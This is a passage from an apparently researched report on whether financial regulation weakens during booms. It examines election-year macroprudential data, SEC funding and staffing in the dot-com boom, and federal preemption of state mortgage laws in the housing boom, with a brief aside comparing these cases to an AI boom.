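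Dagher suggests that strong institutions and low corruption protected Swedish supervision. One country's experience cannot establish that, and he acknowledges that few scholars have studied the politics of this boom, so the missing evidence may partly reflect a lack of research. Sweden also shows that holding supervision steady is not enough, since its banks still lost the equivalent of about 12 percent of national income. Supervisors who work as hard as before may still be too few once banks gain the freedom to lend.

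### Elections, and a longer list of countries

*Electoral cycles in macroprudential regulation* (Müller, 2019) tracked every quarterly change in 58 countries' macroprudential rules from 2000 to 2014, a period that included 221 national elections. These rules protect the financial system as a whole, for example by making banks hold extra capital against mortgages. Because the study included every change, it avoided selecting cases by their outcomes.

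Regulators in his data tightened these rules slightly in an average quarter, which is evidence against any claim that rules constantly loosen. But the average includes both boom years and the years after 2008, when many countries were tightening their rules.

Regulators, on average, stopped tightening in the quarter before an election. Müller's index of capital requirements for particular kinds of lending rose by an average of 0.011 per quarter. The change was 0.020 lower in the quarter before an election, and 0.041 lower compared with other quarters of the same year in the same country. The difference came mostly from regulators not tightening, and Müller found no clear sign that they caught up afterward. The effect is only about a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation, so elections explain a small part of what regulators do. The effect was more than twice its normal size when credit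 was growing unusually fast.

Reverse causation is a much smaller concern here than in the historical cases, because a boom does not set the date of a regular election. The effect was larger before regular elections than before early ones. It was −0.053 where the winner's margin turned out to be small and −0.005, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the rest.

This is good evidence that elections make regulators less willing to restrain a boom, but it doesn't measure what a boom does in years without an election. It also suggests that the pressure came from voters, who wanted the credit that the rules would have restricted. The effect was strongest for rules on mortgages and consumer loans, which voters notice, and Müller found no evidence that pressure from banks explained it. Central bank independence didn't weaken the effect, although it did shield interest-rate decisions from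 elections. Polls show no similar demand for faster AI, so pressure from voters should be weaker in the AI boom.

Regulation can become less strict even when the rules stay the same. A capital rule that was strict enough when house prices were stable may be too lax after prices have doubled, and a flat budget buys less supervision relative to the industry's size as the industry grows. The lack of tightening that Müller reports is therefore a loss of stringency, even though a list of repealed laws would not include it. Some regulators did act during a boom, such as Spain's central bank, which made banks build up extra reserves against future losses.

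Marchionne and colleagues used the widest sample, 138 countries from 1996 to 2017, but they studied how regulatory stringency affects the risk of a crisis, not how booms affect stringency. They found that the risk was highest at middling levels of regulation. They suggest that banks in a partly liberalized system may take more risk but have few ways to spread it, while banks in a fully liberalized system can diversify and strict limits prevent the risk directly. Weak institutions raised the risk of a crisis at any level of regulation.

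Their measure of regulation is 100 minus a country's financial freedom score from the Heritage Foundation, a US think tank. On this scale the United States fell from 30 in the 1990s to 10 in the 2000s and gradually returned to 30 in the 2010s, which matches Dagher's cycle. The European Union's average did not change significantly across the years before, during and after the financial crisis, so the large swings in the United States may not be typical.

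The US figures also suggest that the measure may miss whether supervisors were doing their jobs. On the researchers' curve, moving from 30 to 10 should have made a crisis less likely, yet the worst US banking crisis since the 1930s began at the lower score. One country cannot refute a statistical tendency, but the score covers state ownership and openness to foreign banks as well as regulation. The researchers tried to rule out reverse causation by predicting each country's regulation from other facts about it, including how long it takes to get a warehouse built, the share of workers in public employment and the quality of its democracy. This test is suggestive at best, because a large public sector or a healthy democracy could affect banking crises in other ways.

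### Do rules decay, or do bad rules get fixed?

Dagher's news effect, in which rules decay as people forget the last crash, resembles what the legal scholar Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve" in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018). Lawmakers pass reforms while the public is enraged, and the industry later lobbies quietly to undo them. Coffee draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small, well-funded groups usually defeat large, scattered ones. Investors are a scattered group, and according to *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012), it takes a major crisis to encourage "political entrepreneurs" to pay the cost of organizing them.

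Coffee traces the curve back to the Bubble Act, which Parliament passed before the crash of 1720. He describes the Act as a furious reaction to the crash, but only its long survival looks like one.

Coffee's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act. The laws of the 1930s stood for about half a century, but the retreat from Dodd-Frank began within a few years. Lawmakers repealed parts of it, regulators relaxed others, and the planned limits on bankers' bonuses never took effect. He thinks the law was easy to attack because most people found it hard to understand, the 2008 crisis had produced no villain as vivid as those of 1929, and politicians of both parties like easy credit.

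He dates the turn toward deregulation to 2012, when the US economy was still recovering and well before the change of president in 2017. That timing fits fading attention better than a boom. Aizenman (2009), in *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under- and Over-Regulation*, models the other route, growing confidence, and finds that quiet spells reduce the regulation that a majority will support. Quiet years and rising prices usually come together, so it is seldom possible to tell from history which of them weakened regulation.

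Europe offers a partial test, because just as much time had passed there since the crash, yet by 2018 Coffee saw no comparable retreat from regulation. He suggests this is because no single party can win control of the European Union, so lobbyists cannot undo a law by winning over one leader or one legislature. The same division of power had also made Europe slower to reform after the crash. If he is right, how quickly regulation weakens depends at least as much on the political system as on time or prices.

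The legal scholars Roberta Romano and Larry Ribstein object to the laws passed after crises. Both criticized the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened company auditing after the dot-com accounting scandals, for imposing unnecessary costs. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano also traces the costly implementation of Dodd-Frank to the law's political origins. Dagher notes that regulators had finished 267 of the 390 rules Dodd-Frank required by the end of 2015. A critic writing for the Cato Institute argued that the law was expensive and failed to fix the main causes of the crisis, which were subsidies for risky housing loans and weak capital rules. On this view, loosening regulation a few years after a crash may correct flaws in the laws the crash produced.

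Coffee accepts that some of the loosening he describes looks like a correction of flawed rules. Sarbanes-Oxley led to a requirement for outside auditors to check companies' internal controls, which proved too expensive for smaller companies. Regulators eased it in 2006, and Congress exempted many newer companies in 2012. Coffee also thinks that Dodd-Frank's threshold for closer supervision of banks, $50 billion in assets, was probably too low, and that the $250 billion threshold that replaced it in 2018 may be too high. Silicon Valley Bank had a little over $200 billion in assets when it failed in 2023, which put it between the two thresholds.

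The two sides also disagree about how long bad rules last. Romano worries that a hasty law is hard to remove, and the history of the Bubble Act supports her. The act began as a favor to one company and stayed in force for a century, and some historians think it slowed the industrial revolution by making it hard to raise capital. She proposes sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. But by Coffee's reasoning, that date would usually arrive in a quiet period, when the public has lost interest and the industry is at its strongest. If Dodd-Frank had been set to expire after five years, Congress would have had to renew it in 2015, three years into the retreat he describes.

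## What happened to securities regulation in the dot-com boom?

US share prices, especially those of internet companies, rose steeply from 1995 until March 2000 and then crashed. The SEC kept yearly figures on its funding, staff and caseload throughout, so changes in its day-to-day work during this boom can be compared with changes in the law. Damage to the day-to-day work is easier to show than damage to the law, because most of the well-known deregulation of the period had begun earlier or had other causes. In 2000 the SEC also adopted two rules that tightened oversight, despite strong opposition.

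### The budget and the workload

Congress gave the SEC $300.4 million for 1995 and $315.0 million for 1998, according to the agency's *Budget History*. Consumer prices rose about 7 percent over those three years, so the budget lost roughly 2 percent of its buying power while the boom gathered speed. The budget then grew by 8 percent in 1999, 10 percent in 2000 and 12 percent in 2001, well ahead of inflation, so the stall that Dagher noted ended before share prices peaked.

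Trading grew much faster than the SEC's budget, even in the good years. In 1995, by the SEC's count, trading on the exchanges and Nasdaq, the market where most internet companies listed, totaled $5.9 trillion. For 2000, the SEC recorded $13.7 trillion on the exchanges, and Mondo Visione's *Nasdaq Concludes Record Share and Dollar Volume Year* gives $20.4 trillion for Nasdaq.

| | 1995 | 2000 | Change |
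|---|---|---|---|
| SEC budget | $300 million | $377 million | +25% |
| Trading, exchanges and Nasdaq | $5.9 trillion | $34.1 trillion | +474% |
| Budget per $1 million traded | $51 | $11 | −78% |
| Budget per $1 million traded, exchanges only | $86 | $28 | −68% |

These ratios overstate the loss of oversight. Nasdaq's figures counted many trades twice because dealers stood between buyers and sellers, so the last row leaves Nasdaq out. Higher share prices also raise the value of trading without creating more work for regulators. On the exchanges, the number of shares traded tripled while their value nearly quadrupled.

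Company filings reflect the SEC staff's daily work more closely than trading figures do. According to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002), companies made 61,925 filings in 1991 and 98,745 in 2000, a rise of 59 percent, while the number of staff reviewing them rose 29 percent, from 125 to 161. Each reviewer thus had about 24 percent more filings to handle, a far smaller increase than the trading figures suggest. This comparison starts several years before the boom, but GAO reports that the agency's total workload began to grow faster than its staffing around 1996.

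SEC staff gave some form of review to 13,198 filings in 1991, about 21 percent of the total, and to 8,498 in 2000, less than 9 percent. Reviews per reviewer fell from 106 to 53. SEC officials blamed the surge in initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Staff read every IPO filing in full and had little time left for the annual and quarterly reports of companies that were already public. The SEC aimed to review each company's annual report at least once every three years, but in 2001 it reviewed 2,280 out of 14,060, a rate of about once every six years.

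Other figures looked better. Filings by mutual funds and similar companies more than doubled while the staff reviewing them grew only from 45 to 49, yet the share of filings reviewed rose from 33 to 49 percent, partly because staff counted some filings as reviewed after checking only what was new in them. The enforcement counts also showed no weakening. The number of cases opened rose 65 percent between 1991 and 2000 with 16 percent more investigators, and the SEC's *1999 Annual Performance Report, 2001 Annual Performance Plan* (2000) reports 10 percent more enforcement actions in 1999 than in 1998. But unfinished cases rose from 1,264 to 2,240. The average investigation also got shorter, and GAO could not tell whether the staff had become faster or had chosen easier cases.

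The SEC also had too few staff, even though it had the money to hire more. About a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000, and about 250 positions were vacant in September 2001. Examiners' average tenure fell from 2.9 years in 1992 to 1.9 in 1999, and the SEC estimated that a new employee needed about two years to become fully productive.

Then private hiring cooled, and the share of staff leaving the SEC each year fell from 14 percent in 2000 to 8.5 percent in 2001 and 6 percent in 2002. A general pay rise authorized by Congress did not reach employees until August 2002, so the weaker job market probably accounts for much of the improvement, as the theory of competition for staff predicts. However, some staff received special pay rates in 2001, and others stayed in the hope of the raise.

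The SEC's budget was thin, but Congress granted nearly everything the agency formally asked for. From 1997 to 2001, the annual appropriation was between 96 and 100 percent of the agency's own first estimate, according to SEC figures. The House of Representatives cut the president's request every year, and the Senate put back most of the money or more.

The SEC's budget estimates were modest. GAO found that the SEC started each one from the previous year's appropriation rather than from what its work required, and that budget staff often told the divisions how large an increase they could request, to stay within White House guidance. Because these limits applied before the divisions wrote their requests, a list of refused requests would miss most of the restraint.

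### The fees the SEC could not keep

During the boom, presidents could not dismiss SEC commissioners at will, a protection the commissioners have since lost, but the agency's budget depended on a yearly vote in Congress. The SEC collected fees when companies registered new shares and bonds, when investors sold shares and when one company bid for another. These fees brought in $2.27 billion in 2000, six times the agency's budget (Jickling, 2002, *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity*). The SEC could not spend the surplus, much of which went to the Treasury for general use. Banking regulators funded themselves from fees and earnings, so they did not need a yearly vote.

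Congress saw the surplus mainly as a reason to cut the fees. A 1996 law was meant to lower them over ten years to about what the agency cost to run, but trading grew so fast that receipts rose anyway. Supporters of a further cut argued that a fee far above the cost of regulation was a tax on investment. That was a fair point, though Congress could have lowered the fees and raised the agency's budget at the same time. The Clinton administration opposed the cut, arguing that the money had better uses.

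In June 2001 the House voted for lower fees by 404 to 22, and the bill became law in January 2002. Jickling estimated that it would reduce receipts by $15 billion over ten years, including $1.66 billion in the first year. The same law let the SEC match the salaries of bank examiners, but Congress did not fund the raises, which would have cost $60 million to $80 million a year, less than 5 percent of the first year's fee cut. Of Congress's decisions about the SEC in these years, the fee cut owed the most to the boom, because the surplus it gave back would not have existed otherwise.

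### Four decisions in Congress

Regulators suffered the first of the period's famous defeats over stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. In 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US accounting rules under the SEC's authority, proposed that companies deduct the value of these options from their profits. Technology companies, which paid heavily in options, led the opposition. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a nonbinding resolution against the proposal, and Senator Joseph Lieberman later introduced a bill that would have required SEC approval for every new accounting standard. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, advised the board to give way. He later considered this one of his worst mistakes in the job. In 1995 the board settled for a rule that let companies put the cost in a footnote instead.

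Share prices were roughly flat in 1994, so the boom did not cause this retreat, but it did make the retreat matter more. As share prices climbed, options became worth far more, and profits reported without their cost became more misleading under the same rule. The board made companies deduct the cost in 2004. Even then, after the crash and the scandals that followed, the House voted 312 to 111 to block most of the change, which survived only because the Senate didn't act. The companies' influence on this subject evidently didn't depend on rising share prices.

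The push for the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed over President Clinton's veto in December 1995, also began before the boom. Accounting firms and technology companies had campaigned since the early 1990s against shareholder lawsuits, which they considered mostly frivolous, and the Republicans who won Congress in November 1994 had promised to curb them. The act required shareholders to set out strong evidence of intent to deceive before they could see a company's internal documents. It protected company forecasts that carried suitable warnings, except those made in an IPO, and limited the damages that auditors might owe. It weakened private enforcement but slightly strengthened public enforcement by restoring the SEC's power to pursue people who knowingly assist a fraud, which a 1994 Supreme Court ruling had put in doubt.

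In 1996 Congress took away the states' power to review most large share offerings before sale. Some states had gone beyond checking disclosure and blocked offerings they thought unfair to buyers. Massachusetts at first barred the sale of Apple's shares in 1980 as too risky. An internet company with no profits might have failed such a test, but most states already exempted shares listed on the main exchanges, so the law probably saved few companies from being refused. According to the SEC, the law left states to regulate smaller offerings and advisers who managed less than $25 million. States could also still prosecute fraud. People had complained about duplicate federal and state review for decades, and the case for a single review of a national offering would have been just as strong in a flat market.

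The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 has the best claim to be a product of the boom, though only a partial one. It put most of the derivatives that large institutions traded privately outside the authority of both the SEC and the agency that Brooksley Born had led. It also exempted energy trading on certain electronic platforms, as Enron, the Texas energy company, had lobbied for. But Born's agency had already exempted such contracts in 1993, using authority Congress gave it in 1992. Her 1998 proposal would have reopened a question that most officials considered settled, and in November 1999 the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and her old agency jointly recommended writing the exemption into law.

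Years of prosperity probably strengthened the officials' confidence that big institutions could look after themselves, and so sped up the act's passage. Yet by the time it passed, the Nasdaq had fallen by about half since March. Besides loosening regulation, the act legalized futures on single companies' shares and made the SEC share responsibility for them, which GAO lists among the new demands on an agency that was already behind.

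### Two rules that went the other way

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC proposed in December 1999 and adopted in August 2000, barred companies from giving important news to favored analysts and large investors before everyone else. Wall Street firms objected that executives would respond by saying less. The SEC received nearly 6,000 letters, most from individual investors who wanted the rule. In the final version, the SEC kept the central ban but limited it to conversations with market professionals and shareholders who might trade on the news, and ruled out private lawsuits over breaches.

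The boom had created much of this support. GAO reports that the number of Americans who owned shares rose 61 percent between 1989 and 1998, and that almost half of households owned mutual funds by 2000. A boom that draws in millions of small investors gives a regulator allies as well as opponents, much as Jackson and Roe suggested.

The rule on auditor independence fared worse. Auditors check a company's accounts on behalf of its investors, and by the late 1990s the big accounting firms were earning large sums by selling consulting to the same companies. Levitt feared that an auditor would hesitate to challenge a client that was also buying a computer system from the auditor's firm. His case grew stronger in January 2000, when an outside investigator reported more than 8,000 breaches of the existing independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, mostly by people who held investments in the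 firm's audit clients. The largest firms then agreed to a voluntary check of their own compliance, which found an average of about 30 breaches per firm. The SEC called this small relative to the number of professionals covered.

In June 2000 the SEC proposed to ban auditors from providing several services to their audit clients, including designing financial computer systems and taking over internal audits. Arthur Andersen, Deloitte and KPMG fought the plan. Ernst & Young, which had just sold its consulting business, and PricewaterhouseCoopers, which planned to separate its own, accepted it. Dozens of members of Congress wrote to the SEC to object or ask for delay, and Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, later described threats to block the rule through the agency's budget bill. The House voted to cut $30 million from the SEC's budget request for 2001, but it had also cut the request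 in each of the four previous years, so the cut is poor evidence of retaliation.

The SEC's November 2000 rule let auditors keep designing clients' computer systems as long as the client's managers took responsibility for them. Auditors could also do up to 40 percent of a large client's internal audit work, with no limit for companies with less than $200 million in assets. Instead of the two main bans it had sought, the SEC required companies to publish, for the first time, what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. The rule also gave several older restrictions a firmer basis, so it was stricter than what came before, but the accounting firms kept the most profitable business the SEC had tried to take from them. The published figures showed that Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work.

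Neither rule is a perfect example of tightening during a boom, because the Nasdaq peaked in March 2000. But the SEC proposed Regulation FD while prices were still rising fast, and the broader stock market was close to its record high when the agency adopted the rule in August 2000.

### Enron, Sarbanes-Oxley and the new money

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in separate entities that it kept off its balance sheet. The SEC had not reviewed any of the company's last three annual reports. In the year to September 2001, the accounting board dropped a project on when a company must include such entities in its accounts, and the SEC warned that the existing standards did not deal with them adequately.

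Washington's first response was mild. The president's February 2002 budget proposed raising the SEC's funding from $437.9 million to $466.9 million in 2003, with no extra staff and too little to pay for the agency's new salaries. The response became stronger only after a second, larger scandal. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting, and within five weeks Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, by 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Share prices had been falling for 27 months when WorldCom made its admission, and in that time Congress had exempted derivatives, cut the SEC's fees and left its pay rise unfunded. Falling prices may have helped expose the frauds, but on their own they did not bring tighter oversight.

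Sarbanes-Oxley banned auditors from designing financial systems for their audit clients and from running their internal audits, two bans the SEC had given up in 2000. Senior executives had to personally certify their companies' accounts. A new board took over the inspection of audit firms from the profession. A charge on listed companies funded the board, so it did not depend on yearly appropriations. The act also required the SEC to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, a target the agency had been missing.

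The act authorized $776 million for the SEC in 2003, but an authorization only permits spending, and in December 2002 the agency was still operating at the previous year's funding level because Congress had not passed a budget. The SEC eventually received $716.4 million, 90 percent more than in 2000. More than half of the increase went to new posts, according to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004). But the SEC could not hire fast enough to use all the money. By its own figures, it committed $619.3 million that year and left about $97 million unspent, almost a third of its 1995 budget.

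## What happened to mortgage and bank oversight in the housing boom?

When Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, house prices were rising and subprime mortgages, which go to borrowers with weak credit records, were spreading fast. These loans were uncommon in the early 1990s but made up about a fifth of new mortgages in 2005. Many states passed stricter lending laws during the boom. Federal agencies mostly kept their own rules unchanged, and in 2004 one of them exempted the largest banks from the state laws.

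### Who supervised a mortgage lender

A lender's charter, its license to operate as a bank, determined who supervised it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervised nationally chartered banks, and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised federally chartered thrifts. A state-chartered bank answered to its state and to either the Federal Reserve or the agency that insures deposits. Independent mortgage companies, which took no deposits, were subject to state law and to two federal departments that did not examine them regularly.

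A lender could therefore change its supervisor by changing its charter. Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) note in *The Preemption Effect* that JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved from state to national charters around the time of the 2004 exemption. According to the economist Baker, Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, left the OCC for the OTS in 2007 to escape scrutiny of its lending. The OCC and the OTS were both funded by fees from the institutions they supervised. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *Neglect and Inaction* that this made them reluctant to do anything that might drive a bank to another charter.

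The best-documented case of a captive supervisor is the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which oversaw Washington Mutual, a huge thrift that failed in 2008. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) summarizes a Senate staff report, which found that the OTS had long promoted its thrifts' interests and had resisted another federal agency's attempts to regulate Washington Mutual.

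Banks in general probably did not often shop for a lenient supervisor. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) cites research in which federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did, which gave banks a reason to prefer state supervision. Still, most banks that switched did so because of a merger or a change in the rules on interstate banking. But those ratings measure a bank's soundness, and a mortgage lender might accept a stricter examiner in return for freedom from a state's consumer laws.

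Federal agencies had little spare capacity for oversight because, according to Dagher's count, their staff had returned to its mid-1980s level by the height of the boom.

### The power the Federal Reserve barely used

In 1994, Congress gave the Federal Reserve authority over abusive mortgages through the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act. The act applied to every mortgage lender, whatever its charter. It barred lenders from ignoring a borrower's ability to repay and restricted risky features such as balloon payments, which are large sums due at the end of a loan. However, it covered only the most expensive refinancing and home improvement loans, those with interest more than 10 percentage points above the rate on comparable Treasury debt or fees above 8 percent of the loan. Congress also told the Fed to write further rules against unfair or deceptive lending.

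The Fed wrote one such rule before the crash, in December 2001. It lowered the interest threshold to 8 points, the lowest the act allowed, and made lenders count the price of a much-criticized type of credit insurance toward a loan's cost. Lenders largely stopped selling the insurance. The lower threshold had much less effect because most subprime loans still fell below it. Even at the peak in 2005, the act covered only about 36,000 loans, less than half a percent of that year's refinancing and home improvement loans, according to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024).

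Consumer groups kept reporting abuses to the Fed, but it did not write another rule until July 2008. That rule required lenders to verify that borrowers could repay, and it applied to a new category of loans meant to cover the whole subprime market. By then that market had shrunk drastically.

Fed officials gave several reasons for waiting. Nobody regularly examined the independent companies that made many of the loans, so a new rule might go unenforced. Officials also expected abusive lenders to get around any list of forbidden practices, and feared that a rule would cut off credit to people who had only recently been able to borrow. The success of the insurance change weakens the enforcement argument. The worry about credit was more serious, because a balloon payment that could ruin one borrower could suit another whose income was rising.

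The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, criticized the Fed for making only minimal changes to its rules and for rejecting proposals from its own staff, the Treasury and consumer groups. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman from 2006, had shared his colleagues' doubts about the 1994 act but later concluded that it was probably the best tool they had.

The Fed did not loosen its mortgage rules in these years, but they became less effective as fringe lending practices became common. The officials' explanations also resemble the argument about the downsides of restraint more than the one about optimism. Many knew that some of the lending was abusive but thought that stopping it would hurt poorer borrowers too much.

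### Georgia's law and the rating agencies

State oversight of mortgages grew during the boom, at least on paper. North Carolina passed the first comprehensive state law against predatory lending in 1999. By the end of 2007, 25 states and the District of Columbia had laws modeled on the 1994 federal act. Eight of these copied the federal law's narrow coverage, in several cases to block stricter city rules. Ding and colleagues, who also count some laws of other types, found that 20 states had strong laws.

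Georgia's law was the strictest. Governor Roy Barnes backed a bill based on a model that consumer groups had drafted, and made many changes to satisfy lenders. The Georgia Bankers Association publicly supported the final version, according to Fort (2003), a state senator who had sponsored an earlier bill. Barnes signed the act in April 2002, and it took effect on October 1.

The most important clause of Georgia's law dealt with buyers of mortgages. Lenders usually sold their loans to firms that pooled them and issued securities backed by the borrowers' payments. A borrower with an abusive loan might then find that the original lender had gone bankrupt and the new owner disclaimed responsibility. Georgia let borrowers with the most expensive loans sue whoever held the mortgage. Borrowers with loans in a middle category could do so only if they were in default or facing foreclosure. The remaining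 loans, which were most of the market, were subject to a few basic prohibitions and, in Fort's reading, carried no liability for buyers.

In November 2002 Barnes lost re-election. On January 16, 2003, the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's announced that from February it would not rate securities containing any loans covered by the act. Investors relied on ratings, so this threatened to make Georgia mortgages impossible to sell. The law firm WilmerHale (2003) told its clients that Moody's had soon made a similar announcement. Fitch, the other large agency, also refused to rate these securities. Countrywide stopped making subprime loans in the state. Sonny Perdue, the new governor, and leading legislators promised quick changes.

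Fort accused S&P of misreading the law and interfering in politics. He pointed out that the agency earned fees from subprime securities and had waited until the fourth day of the legislative session to object to a law passed nine months earlier. He asked whether lenders had paid for or requested the announcement, but offered no evidence that they had.

The agencies' treatment of other lending laws supports a more innocent explanation. S&P kept rating securities with loans made under New York City's law, and Moody's accepted New Jersey's. Fitch told National Mortgage News that it objected to Georgia's unlimited liability because it could not rate losses that "cannot be determined or estimated in advance", and that laws capping the losses were less of a problem. So the agencies were objecting to one way of enforcing a lending law, even if their self-interest made them quick to object.

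In March 2003 Perdue signed an amendment that capped damages at the size of the loan and ended punitive damages and class actions against holders of mortgage securities. Buyers of loans in the middle category were no longer liable. S&P resumed its ratings. AARP, the organization for older Americans that had drafted the model law, endorsed the compromise. But its Georgia advocacy director said, "The banks got exactly what they wanted" (Romero 2003, *Georgia lending law now toothless*).

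The growth of the mortgage market gave the rating agencies their power over Georgia. According to Fort, lenders and banks issued more than $134 billion of subprime securities in 2002, 40 percent more than in 2001. A state that depended on local banks for mortgages could have ignored S&P. But the change of governor also mattered, and the election may have contributed as much to Georgia's retreat as the boom did.

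### The 2004 exemption

The amendment had weakened Georgia's lending law, and preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, weakened it further. The OTS had exempted federal thrifts from state lending laws in 1996, and in January 2003 it confirmed that the exemption covered Georgia's law. National City, a bank that owned the subprime lender First Franklin, then asked the OCC for the same treatment. The OCC agreed on July 30, 2003, and exempted every national bank in the state.

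Under the March amendment, state-chartered banks were to have the same freedom as national banks. On August 5, Georgia's banking commissioner therefore announced in Sorrell (2003), *Effect of Preemption of Georgia Fair Lending Act by the OCC*, that the act no longer applied to them either. Ten months after taking effect, the toughest lending law in the country applied mainly to independent mortgage companies.

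In January 2004 the OCC extended the exemption nationwide. Its new rule overrode state laws that "obstruct, impair or condition" a national bank's lending, including limits on loan terms. It also covered the mortgage companies that national banks owned. A companion rule confirmed that only the OCC, not the states, could examine these banks.

The OCC (2004) gave respectable reasons for this. Courts had often held that states could not restrict powers that federal law gave to national banks, and banks operating in dozens of states faced dozens of sets of rules. John Hawke, who headed the agency, said there was "scant evidence" of predatory lending by regulated banks. The OCC also adopted its own standard, which barred consumer loans that relied on seizing the borrower's home for repayment but had no equivalent to the states' detailed limits on fees and penalties.

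Research by the OCC's own staff partly supports the argument about costs. Whalen (2004), in *The Wealth Effects of OCC Preemption Announcements*, tracked the share prices of 118 bank holding companies as the agency announced its decisions. National banks as a group did not clearly gain, but smaller ones that operated in several states did, which makes sense if complying with many different laws burdens them most. Share prices can't show whether investors expected lower legal costs or more profit from risky loans.

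Like the OCC, the SEC made a concession to banks that year. It let the largest investment banks calculate their capital in a way that allowed them to borrow more if they volunteered for its supervision. The program brought unsupervised parent companies under some oversight, but the banks wanted it mainly to avoid stricter European rules, and the SEC closed it in 2008. Meanwhile, most banks paid nothing for deposit insurance, and the supervisor of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage buyers, had to seek its budget from Congress each year.

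### What the exemption did to lending

The 2004 rule is useful to economists because it changed the law on a known date, for some lenders but not others, and only in states with strong laws. Ding and colleagues used this to study about 1.1 million subprime and similar mortgages that lenders made from 2002 to 2006 and sold to investors. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008, and they adjusted for borrowers' credit scores, local house prices and unemployment.

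Before the rule exempted national banks from state laws, the odds of default on their fixed-rate refinancing loans were 35 percent lower in states with strong laws than in other states. Afterward they were only 14 percent lower, so the relative odds had risen by about 32 percent. Independent companies still had to obey the state laws, and their relative odds rose by about 10 percent, presumably because conditions in those states were getting worse. The researchers divided 1.32 by 1.10 and attributed the resulting 20 percent increase to the exemption.

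They also found that riskier loans were the likely cause. In the states with strong laws, the relative odds that a fixed-rate refinancing loan had risky features rose by about 50 percent for national banks between 2002–2003 and 2005–2006, compared with about 18 percent for the independent companies.

The results for other loans were much weaker. The exemption had no clear effect on mortgages for buying a home, which many state laws barely covered. It also made almost no difference to defaults on adjustable-rate refinancing loans. The estimated rise was 1 percent for loans made in 2004 and zero for later ones. This is harder to explain because the state laws did restrict refinancing. The study also left out loans that had failed or been paid off before December 2006, and loans that banks kept on their own books. National banks' loans remained safer on average than those of independent companies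 throughout.

Di Maggio and colleagues used a larger sample of nearly 7 million loans. In states with strong laws, they compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, so that a local surge in demand could not account for the difference. After the exemption, national banks' loans became about 15 percentage points more likely to carry a penalty for early repayment, relative to other lenders' loans. The average rate was about 32 percent. Such penalties trap borrowers in expensive loans. The average credit score of national banks' borrowers fell by about 41 points.

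The researchers also ran a stricter test that added loans from states without strong laws, to account for anything that changed national banks everywhere in 2004. Both estimated effects were smaller in this test. Credit scores fell by only about 10 points, and the rise in penalties remained significant. So most of the apparent decline in borrowers' credit quality came from something other than the exemption.

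The exemption also affected lenders it did not cover. *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) finds that in counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors began to offer more loans with risky features the state laws did not forbid, such as interest-only payments, and attracted borrowers with low introductory rates. The paper's 2015 draft also reported that these competitors' loans were 3.5 percent more likely to default. If these findings are right, Ding and colleagues probably underestimated the exemption's effect, because they treated the independent companies as unaffected by it.

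The extra lending added to the boom. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, estimate that the exemption raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006 and annual growth in house prices by 3.3 percent. Late payments fell at first, so the exemption would have looked harmless in its first two years, but they rose in the bust.

### Lobbying, contributions and votes

These studies measure what happened after federal officials loosened oversight, but they don't explain why officials did it. The main evidence on political influence comes from two teams that compared the mortgage industry's political spending with its lending and with votes in Congress.

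*A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) combined the lobbying reports that US law requires with records of lenders' mortgages. Lenders that lobbied on mortgage issues between 2000 and 2007 made bigger loans relative to borrowers' incomes than other lenders. Their lending also grew faster, as did the share of it they sold to investors. In 2008, delinquencies were higher in the areas where these lenders had grown fastest. Their share prices fell unusually far when Lehman Brothers collapsed and rose unusually fast when the government announced its bailout. They were also more likely than other lenders to receive bailout money.

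Lobbying may have helped these lenders keep the rules loose, but companies that already planned to make risky loans also had more reason to lobby, because strict rules would have hurt them more. Either explanation would produce the same correlation, so the study is stronger evidence that the lenders that lobbied were among the most dangerous than that their lobbying worked.

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi found in *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion* (2013) that, from 2002, mortgage companies increasingly directed campaign contributions to representatives whose districts had many subprime borrowers. Over the following years, both the contributions and the share of subprime borrowers became better predictors of how representatives voted on housing. In a 2010 study of the crisis, they found that representatives who had received more money from the financial industry were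 more likely to vote for the 2008 bailout. Those whose constituents were defaulting in large numbers were more likely to support help for homeowners facing foreclosure.

Contributions are hard to interpret because companies give to politicians who already agree with them. Contributions were also linked to subprime districts, where a representative might have voted for easier credit because voters wanted it. Controlling for the number of subprime borrowers helps, but it doesn't account for how strongly those borrowers felt or what the representative believed. Money probably had some influence, since companies would presumably stop giving if they got nothing for it, but it isn't clear from the data how much.

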